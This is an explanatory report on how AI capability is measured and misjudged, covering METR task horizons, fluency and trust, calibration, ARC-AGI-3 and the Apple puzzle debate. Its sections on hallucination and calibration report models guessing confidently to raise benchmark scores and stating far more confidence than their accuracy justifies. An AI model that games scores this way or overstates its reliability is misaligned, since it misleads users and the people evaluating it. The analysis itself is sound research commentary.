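Setting *h* to 16 hours and *p* to 80% at 3 hours gives a *k* of about 0.83. The curve then predicts success on 91% of one-hour tasks. Predicted success reaches 95% only for tasks of about 27 minutes, and 99% for tasks of about four minutes. The last two figures are rough extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result. The extrapolations still show that somebody who needs the work to be right nearly every time can rely on a model with a 16-hour horizon only for much shorter tasks.

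Compounding error alone doesn't explain the gap between a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours. If the model's failures built up at a constant rate as tasks got longer, its 80% horizon would be about 5 hours. The shorter measured horizon suggests that some fairly short tasks are hard for reasons other than length. METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, fit this explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with the mixed group, and a user may not know in advance which group a task belongs to.

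METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate would drop to half. Its true horizon could be much longer than 16 hours, and comparing two such models would mean little. The 80% figure is easier to measure because 3 hours is well within the range of the tasks.

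METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can mark the results, so harder tasks of the same kind wouldn't settle how well agents can run a shop or deal with a tax client. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The people it timed also had little background knowledge of each project, like a new employee or a freelancer. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do a day's work as well as somebody who already knows the job.

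## Why fluent answers make systems seem more capable than they are

Most users can't check an AI system's work as closely as METR does, so they judge the system partly by how well it writes. People often hesitate or get vague when talking about a subject they don't know, but language models often show neither sign when they are wrong.

### What people saw in ELIZA

People mistook conversation for understanding as soon as programs could converse. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described a chatbot called ELIZA. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) explain in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that it responded to keywords in what the user typed and, if it found none, made a remark with no content. Such a rule can turn "I'm worried about my brother" into "Why are you worried about your brother?" by swapping the pronouns and asking why. In its best-known version, ELIZA imitated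 a Rogerian therapist. This role suited the program because such a therapist mostly reflects a client's statements back, and so can say very little without seeming ignorant.

Weizenbaum noticed that most users soon treated ELIZA as a person and told it deeply personal secrets, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect, according to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026). The article describes an experiment in which ten people read self-descriptions by 70 humans and seven chatbots. They correctly told human from machine about 83% of the time, but they could still identify traits such as openness in the chatbots' texts. The researchers had asked them to rate personality, so the experiment can't show how often people attribute personality to chatbots unprompted.

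ELIZA also served as a baseline in recent Turing tests, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. Modern systems often pass these tests. Bergen, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" (*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). A system can therefore pass without being competent at anything except conversation.

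Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that chatbots' fluent, first-person language and the name "artificial intelligence" both encourage people to think of chatbots as individual minds. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, had wanted to call it "complex information processing".

### How style affects trust

In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands had people read chatbot conversations about *The Lord of the Rings* that varied in fluency and accuracy. The university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that people rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

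Accuracy could still have made a difference. Suppose that a curt, inaccurate chatbot gets a rating of *b*, that fluency adds *f* and that accuracy adds *a*. The fluent, inaccurate chatbot in the comparison then gets *b* + *f* and the curt, accurate one gets *b* + *a*, which are equal if *f* = *a*. On this simple model, fluency raised the rating as much as accuracy did, and a chatbot with both would have been rated higher than either.

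Friendliness can have a similar effect. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you* describes a Penn State experiment in which 477 people used a fake health assistant that gave some false information, including a claim that ginger could work better than chemotherapy. Some people got a version that made small talk, remembered details and typed its answers gradually. They trusted it more than others trusted a plainer version, even when it was wrong. S. Shyam Sundar, who led the research, thinks conversation suppresses people's usual assumption that machines are too rigid to make judgements.

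A button for checking the assistant's claims made almost no difference unless people clicked it. Those who checked trusted the assistant much less, but only half did so when they were free to choose. Other irrelevant details can improve a chatbot's ratings. NYU Tandon's *Faster Isn't Better* reports an experiment in which users found a chatbot most useful when it took nine seconds to respond.

Citations can give readers false confidence in an answer. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports results from HalluHard, a test of multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search failed the check that a cited source exists 7% of the time, and the check that the source supports the claim 29.5% of the time. A reader who only confirmed that the sources were real would miss most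 of these errors.

Language models can also overrate writing because of its style. Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate sentences for literary quality. According to Malay Mail's *‘Ripe for exploitation’* (2026), the models gave high marks to near-nonsense such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", even with reasoning switched on. The work has not yet been peer reviewed, but if the finding holds up, it matters for training because developers increasingly use models to judge other models' output.

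### What an exam result predicts

Even a correct answer can mislead if people assume that an AI system's abilities go together as a person's do. If ρ is the correlation between two skills, the best straight-line prediction of somebody's z-score in the second from their z-score in the first is

z₂ = ρ z₁

Suppose that, among people, scores on a law exam have a correlation of 0.7 with skill at advising clients. Someone who scores 2 standard deviations above average on the exam would be expected to be about 1.4 above average at advising clients. If the correlation among AI systems were 0.1, the same exam score would predict an advantage of only 0.2. Both correlations are invented, but people who see a model pass an exam tend to assume something like the human correlation.

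Exams for people also assume, as Mitchell notes, that the candidate hasn't memorised large parts of the internet or thousands of books. An exam might use 200 questions out of many thousands of equally suitable ones. A student can't memorise the answers to them all, so they have to learn general principles, which also help with real cases. But a model may be able to match a new question to one of many similar ones in its training data. That makes its score a weaker guide to how it would handle real cases, even if the test questions themselves weren't in the training data.

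Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called ChatGPT "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world". Mitchell objects that comparisons like this rest on benchmarks, not on extended assessment in real settings. An exam result is useful evidence of how a system handles similar questions, but it is doubtful evidence of how well the system would do the rest of the job.

### Why models guess

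In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly from OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers argue that the first stage of training produces such errors and that later stages fail to remove them because developers' tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

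Spelling follows patterns, so a large model rarely gets it wrong, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, when there are equal numbers of each. Leaving out two correction terms that are often small, they prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting

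A model with no information about somebody's birthday might give all 365 dates the same probability. Since it can't tell the true date from the others, it will sort half of the statements wrongly. The formula then predicts that almost every date it writes will be wrong, and a random date is indeed wrong 364 times out of 365. A related result concerns facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

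A model could avoid these errors by responding "I don't know", and later training could teach it to. But most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores better whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

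OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the problem with results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and take away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

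p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point. With this penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51. At 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model should answer only if it is very likely to be right.

The argument proves that guessing raises scores on most tests, but it doesn't measure how much hallucination comes from developers pursuing those scores. Human feedback probably contributes too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the people who compare responses during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training then strengthens the style that makes users too trusting. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the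 argument, acknowledges that search, consistency checks and human feedback can all reduce hallucination, but adds that it persists even in the best models.

### What it means to be calibrated

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence will be right. The table shows 100 answers from a hypothetical overconfident model.

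| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 5 points |
| Average or total | 100 | 70 | 70% | 12 points |

The model's average confidence is 0.6 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%, which is 12 points higher than its accuracy. A user who checked only the answers with confidence below 90% would miss 12 of the 30 errors.

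A model that gave 70% confidence for every answer and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find the errors. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the model that always gives 70%, about 0.66 for the model in the table and 1 for perfect separation.

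### How well current models' confidence matches their accuracy

The newest results differ widely between models. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text and state their confidence. The last column gives the share of all answers that named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confident and wrong |
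|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 16.7% | 23.0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 43% | 5.1% |

All five models were usually wrong when naming an author from a single text, but Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was more than eight times as confident as its accuracy justified. This is good evidence that at least one AI system can tell when it is likely to be wrong. However, the task is obviously hard, which may make low confidence easier to learn than on questions that look easy.

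*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that confidence matched accuracy less closely on questions that models researched as agents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. In the simpler version of the test, 123 answers fell in this range, and their average confidence was 98.5. If that confidence had been accurate, about two of them would have been wrong, but 21 were. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence scores.

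In research mathematics, one model's confidence gave some indication of whether it would succeed. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13 after an audit and had it attempt the remaining 87. Its estimates separated successes from failures with a score of 0.714, where 0.5 is chance. The set left out conjectures it rated below 50%, which may have made successes and failures harder to tell apart.

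People's confidence isn't perfect either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between stated probabilities and actual outcomes, so lower is better. Two models beat the human tester, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but one tester can't represent people in general. In the same test, newer models weren't always better calibrated, although larger size and more reasoning usually helped.

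All of these tests relied on asking the models for a number, which most users never do. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) instead examined phrases such as "I think" or "might" that five open-weight models used without prompting. Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no such hedge. The wording separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, barely better than chance.

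Sadi and colleagues also removed a crucial detail from each of 142 questions. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The five models, none of them a leading commercial model, asked for the missing detail or declined to answer only 34% of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, up from 39% for the complete questions, and only 5.7% of the answers mentioned an assumption or the missing context. The models may have hedged less because they were told to answer concisely and used little or no reasoning.

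Tests that penalise wrong answers show that models have improved, but the best ones still guess often. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced one such test, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. It adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives none for declining, with final scores on a scale from −100 to 100. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and that the best scored 13. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra now leads with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

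Claude Fable 5.1 answers 67% of the questions correctly. Its score of 43 is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so it must answer about 24% wrongly and decline about 9%. It therefore gives a wrong answer to nearly three-quarters of the questions it doesn't get right. The same calculation gives 86% for GPT-5.5, which got 57% right and scored 20 on Artificial Analysis' earlier ranking. Some of this guessing is reasonable under the test's rules, since answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. But a user who wants medical or legal information may need the system to answer only when that chance is much higher.

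The tiny MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate of such errors, at 1%. A model can get a very low rate by declining nearly everything, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. OpenAI gives a related example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline to answer, while one that has learned some must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

### How people underrate AI systems

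Inferring one skill from another can also make a system seem less capable than it is. A person who can't count the letters in a short word probably can't write good software, but a language model might. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes single letters hard to count. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one D.

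Famous failures can also leave a lasting impression. In February 2023, Google published a demonstration in which its new chatbot, Bard, wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken such pictures in 2004, as Clubic's *Hallucinations de l'IA* recounts. That one error is weak evidence of how often Bard was wrong and no evidence about the models that replaced it.

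Viral examples are an especially poor guide to error rates because people share the strangest failures. If a system fails on one question in 10,000 and people ask it 10 million questions a day, it will produce about 1,000 failures daily, more than enough for a steady supply of screenshots. Some viral failures do reveal a common fault. The car-wash question did, but establishing that took repeated tests on many models.

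Many people also judge AI by a free or outdated model. On HalluHard without web search, the average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model tested, and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Web search lowered GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate to 38.2%. That is still high on difficult questions, but someone who had used only the smallest model would have a poor idea of what the larger one could do.

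Published research can encourage the same mistake. A team at Washington State University gave ChatGPT 719 hypotheses from business journals and asked ten times whether each was true. Sada El-Balad's *دراسة.. ChatGPT يخطئ في العلم أكثر مما تتوقع* reports that it was right about 80% of the time, which the team adjusted to 60% to allow for guessing ((80 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.6). It recognised only 16.4% of the false hypotheses, and it answered repeated questions consistently only 73% of the time. The lead researcher, Mesut Cicek, concluded that current AI tools don't understand the world as people do and warned of a "fluency trap". But his team tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022, and GPT-5 mini, a small model. The results are a fair warning to users of those models, but they don't show how the strongest current systems would do on the same hypotheses.

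## Whether the weaknesses are shrinking and what they say about understanding

Many of the failures described so far come from models that developers have since replaced. The best evidence against the critics is how fast newer models have improved, including on tests that researchers built to expose narrowness. Critics can reply that a higher score may only mean developers have fixed the faults that a particular test detects.

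### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes simple video games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games use basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so facts learned from the web should help little.

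The score depends on how quickly the player works out what to do. If people who finish a level typically take *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, its score for the level is

(h/a)²

with a cap slightly above 1, and an unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count for more, and the AI has to stop once it has used five times the human number of actions. A model that finished only the first two levels of every five-level game, as slowly as the rules allow, would score 0.8%. The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

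Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, or 99.9% with a different harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted games that at least two of them had finished, so the 100% isn't an average person's score.

### What the two harnesses do

The harness determines what the model retains from one move of a game to the next. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down and loses the rest of its reasoning.

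The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for that model. It carries the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step developers call compaction.

The two headline scores also came from runs with different amounts of reasoning. At the maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Across all settings, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and were at least 96.7% with the adapter. Much of the model's apparent difficulty with the games therefore came from having to keep track of them.

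OpenAI had already made this argument about an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning. No leading model had got past the first level of that game on the official leaderboard.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives newer results, which the foundation released in December.

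| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same help. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because people also remember what they were just thinking. Either way, the rise since March is very large.

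While playing, GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a compact shorthand it invented for the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned. One note recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then others to handle combat and moving patrols and to check its predictions against what happened.

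With the adapter, the model at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more trial and error than people, even when it succeeded. ARC Prize now calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim the model has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the problems the agents running shops faced.

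### Trick questions

SimpleBench tests common sense with questions about space, time and social situations, many of them deliberately misleading. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024. Claude Fable 5 scored 81.9% in June 2026, just below the human score of 83.7%, and still led the ranking in November.

The remaining gap between the model and human scores is too small to mean much. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the test has 213 questions, and the reported score is the average of five runs. With that many questions, the 95% margin of error on the model's score is up to about 5 points. The human score is even less certain because it comes from nine people who answered only some of the questions. The standard prompt also tells models that they "always pick the most realistic answer", which is a useful hint on a test where the obvious calculation is often wrong.

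### Why a higher score may mean less than it seems

Once a test becomes well known, developers have a reason to train for it. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or any colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for those numbers.

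This shows that the model had trained on ARC material, but not how much that raised its score. The training could have helped even if the private test puzzles stayed secret. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check its solutions with a program, train it on the reasoning that worked and repeat this millions of times. Few of the test puzzles would then be truly unfamiliar to the model.

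Specialised systems can score highly on ARC without general ability. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million weights that was trained only on ARC puzzles and can't do anything else. It solved about 76% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Some of that drop is expected, because people spend about ten times as long on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

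Critics can also point out that researchers keep finding new gaps. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes how each ARC benchmark addressed limitations that progress on the previous one had revealed. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, to test whether systems can create new ideas. But designers of such tests look for tasks that current systems fail, so low scores at launch are expected. The time it takes to close the gap is more informative. The best scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% for about five years, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to almost 100% with the adapter in six months.

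The critics' other reply, that average performance can improve while the worst failures remain, is harder to dismiss. KataGo's blind spots are a real example. As a simple illustration, suppose that a system always fails on a rare kind of case that makes up 1% of its work, and that improvements elsewhere cut its overall error rate from 10% to 2%. Those cases would go from causing a tenth of its errors to causing half. Users would see far fewer errors and would probably check less, but the system would be no safer for anyone with a rare case.

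### How to tell general improvement from patching

One way is to compare the gain on a test that developers may have trained for with the gain on a new test of the same ability:

transfer = gain on the new test / gain on the known test

Suppose a developer's old model scores 40% on both a known test and a new one, and its new model scores 90% on the known test. If the new model scores 85% on the new test, the transfer is 45/50, or 0.9, and most of the improvement is general. If it scores 45%, the transfer is 5/50, or 0.1, and the developer has mostly taught it the known test. The comparison works only if the developer had no access to the new test while training the model.

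ARC-AGI-3 partly meets this condition. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept another 110 private, with deliberately different rules. But the general format had been public since a preview in July 2025, so companies had more than a year to generate practice games before GPT-6 Astra's release. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did. The first scores on ARC-AGI-4, from models that existed before its launch, should be better evidence of how far the models' abilities carry over to new tasks.

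Researchers can also test for the underlying fault with new examples instead of the famous one. They did this with the gift-card version of the car-wash question and the new attacks on each defended version of KataGo.

General improvement should also raise abilities that nobody was trying to improve. In *AI #197*, the AI commentator thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but wrote that it "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". This is one user's impression, but it is a reason to retest abilities that a company doesn't advertise.

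### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

The argument over what failures mean became especially heated in June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models collapsed on puzzles as the puzzles grew. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size they could control:

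- Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one
- Checker Jumping, in which *n* red and *n* blue pieces on a line have to change places by sliding and jumping
- River Crossing, in which *n* actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too
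- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern

A program checked each move. On the smallest puzzles, models without step-by-step reasoning matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning helped with medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to reason less, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models don't develop general problem-solving abilities.

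The sudden collapse on Tower of Hanoi is partly a result of how the puzzle grows. The shortest solution moves the top *n* − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest disk, then moves the others back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives

2ⁿ − 1

or 255 moves for 8 disks and 1,023 for 10. Errors compound over these moves as they do over the steps of an agent's long task. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its 8-disk puzzles, which would correspond to a success rate of about 99.3% per move. The same rate predicts success on 43% of 7-disk puzzles, 3% of 9-disk puzzles and 0.1% of 10-disk puzzles. A small, constant error rate can thus look like a sudden loss of ability.

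Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation by removing the randomness from how DeepSeek-R1 chooses its words. The model still collapsed, so that randomness wasn't the main cause. But a model can make occasional mistakes without any randomness, so the test doesn't rule out a steady error rate.

But a steady error rate can't explain the differences between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing examples are rarer on the web, so the models had seen fewer of them.

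### The objections to Apple's results

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he wrote largely with Claude Opus, objected that some answers were too long for the models to write. At about 10 tokens per move, a complete solution needs roughly

10(2ⁿ − 1)

tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000, which is enough for 12 disks (40,950 tokens) but not for 13 (81,910). The objection is therefore correct for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed those with more than 12 disks. It can't explain a collapse at 8 disks, where the answer needs only about 2,550 tokens.

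An earlier version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at 6 or 7 disks, close to where the models failed, because it assumed that the models wrote out the whole list again at every step. He corrected this after readers pointed out that the models didn't do that. He now argues that they chose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That probably explains some failures. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with 8 disks the first error typically came around move 40 of 255, and saving space alone is unlikely to explain an error that early.

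Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. The team later limited its analysis to fewer than six pairs, but defended its conclusion on the grounds that most models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models did so with very high accuracy, although he ran too few trials for a reliable figure. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the program is so well known that models have probably seen it in training, and compared using it to answering a calculus exam with software. Their reply is fair if the aim is to test whether a model can follow a procedure by itself. But writing the program is sensible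 for someone who just wants the puzzle solved, since the solution takes 32,767 moves and few people would write them out by hand.

### What survives

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two disputed puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time, starting each request where the last had ended, so that no answer was too long. The model still struggled with about 8 disks or more. Two copies working together did worse, struggling from 4 disks and often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

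Gemini 2.5 Pro easily handled the solvable River Crossing puzzles with two or three pairs. It even solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but did badly with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. With four places in the boat, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring it back. Everyone travels with their own agent, so no crossing breaks the rule about rival agents. Repeating this 98 times and then taking the last two pairs across requires 197 crossings but almost no planning. With five pairs and three places, pairs have to separate, and the solver must check at every step who is left with whom.

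So the 2025 models made mistakes in long procedures even when they had enough room and knew the method, and their success depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The claim that they had reached a general limit on reasoning doesn't hold. The experiments also can't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do. To succeed on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra had to make long sequences of correct moves in games it had to work out for itself.

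### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about their language, from performance, what they say. A tired speaker may make a grammatical mistake without having forgotten the grammar. Similarly, an AI model may fail because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. It may also succeed without the knowledge, through a shortcut or a lucky guess.

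Let *k* be the share of questions for which a system has the required knowledge, *u* the probability that it uses that knowledge successfully, and *g* the probability that it gets the right answer without it. Its score is then

ku + (1 − k)g

A score of 60% could come from three different systems. One has the knowledge for every question but uses it only 60% of the time. Another has the knowledge for half the questions, always uses it, and gets a fifth of the rest right by guessing (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). A third has none of the knowledge and gets 60% from shortcuts. Further tests can distinguish them. The first system should score higher under better working conditions, and the third should score lower on questions without the usual shortcuts.

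Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let Claude Opus 4.6 search its past moves with code while playing ARC-AGI-3 games. In one game its score rose from 0% to 97.1%, so the earlier zero didn't show that the model was incapable of playing. In another game it scored 0% with or without the harness.

Such a result may partly reflect the skill of the people who designed the harness, though. The Duke team had developed it on three of the public games, and the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't count specially built harnesses as evidence of general ability. GPT-6 Astra's gain from the Provider Adapter is better evidence, because keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about how to play.

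SaliTrap supports the same conclusion, since the models retested there had failed to act on a physical fact that they could usually state when asked the right question. But that ability is of limited use to a person who doesn't know what to ask.

### The same standard for people

People also fail to use what they know. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look different in length because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. In another example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. They can do the arithmetic, but the obvious answer comes to mind first, much as the short distance does in the car-wash question. More than a quarter of people got that question wrong too.

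Human reasoning depends on familiar content too. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people had to decide which cards to turn over to test a rule about letters and numbers, and most chose wrongly. When later researchers kept the logic but made the rule about who is old enough to drink beer, most chose correctly. This makes it hard to accept the ARC Prize Foundation's claim that AI models' reasoning is limited by their knowledge of a subject but people's is not.

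Nobody concludes from these mistakes that people don't understand prices or rules, so it would be inconsistent to conclude that about a model from a single mistake of the same kind. But human mistakes can often be anticipated, because people share most of their biases and psychologists have studied them for decades. A model's errors are harder to predict from its successes, whereas a person who can plan a 31-move solution could almost always learn an 11-move puzzle.

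### What failures say about understanding

Someone who understands a principle can normally apply it when the wording, the numbers or the setting changes. If a model's success depends on such details, it has probably learned something narrower than the principle. The case for a lack of understanding is strongest when the model still fails after researchers have given it the missing facts and enough room to answer, and when it fails on many versions of the task. Many of the failures that spread online don't meet this standard, but some of the results on Tower of Hanoi come close.

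The case against this view is that a failure usually shows a limit in one area. A chess player who misses a threat may still understand chess. Models have also done things that are hard to explain as memorisation. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of a 1979 conjecture in theoretical computer science. No earlier proof existed for the models to copy. Both companies also published versions that a computer can check step by step, though no full review by human mathematicians had been documented. But mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to train models in, so these proofs are weak evidence of judgement elsewhere.

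Shojaee and colleagues also appeal to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagined a person who gives fluent answers to questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. A common reply is that the understanding might belong to the whole system of person, rules and records. Whoever is right, the argument applies equally to a system that never makes a mistake, so a model's failures don't support it and a perfect score wouldn't refute it.

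Much of the disagreement depends on what "understanding" means. If understanding a game means having a model of its rules for predicting and planning, GPT-6 Astra's notes and play are good evidence that it understood many of the ARC-AGI-3 games. If understanding also has to hold up when irrelevant details change, the experiments on rewording and hidden constraints show that several models did not understand some of the questions they could answer. If it requires something beyond behaviour, as Searle thought, benchmarks cannot show whether a system understands.

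## Evidence from medicine, law and the military

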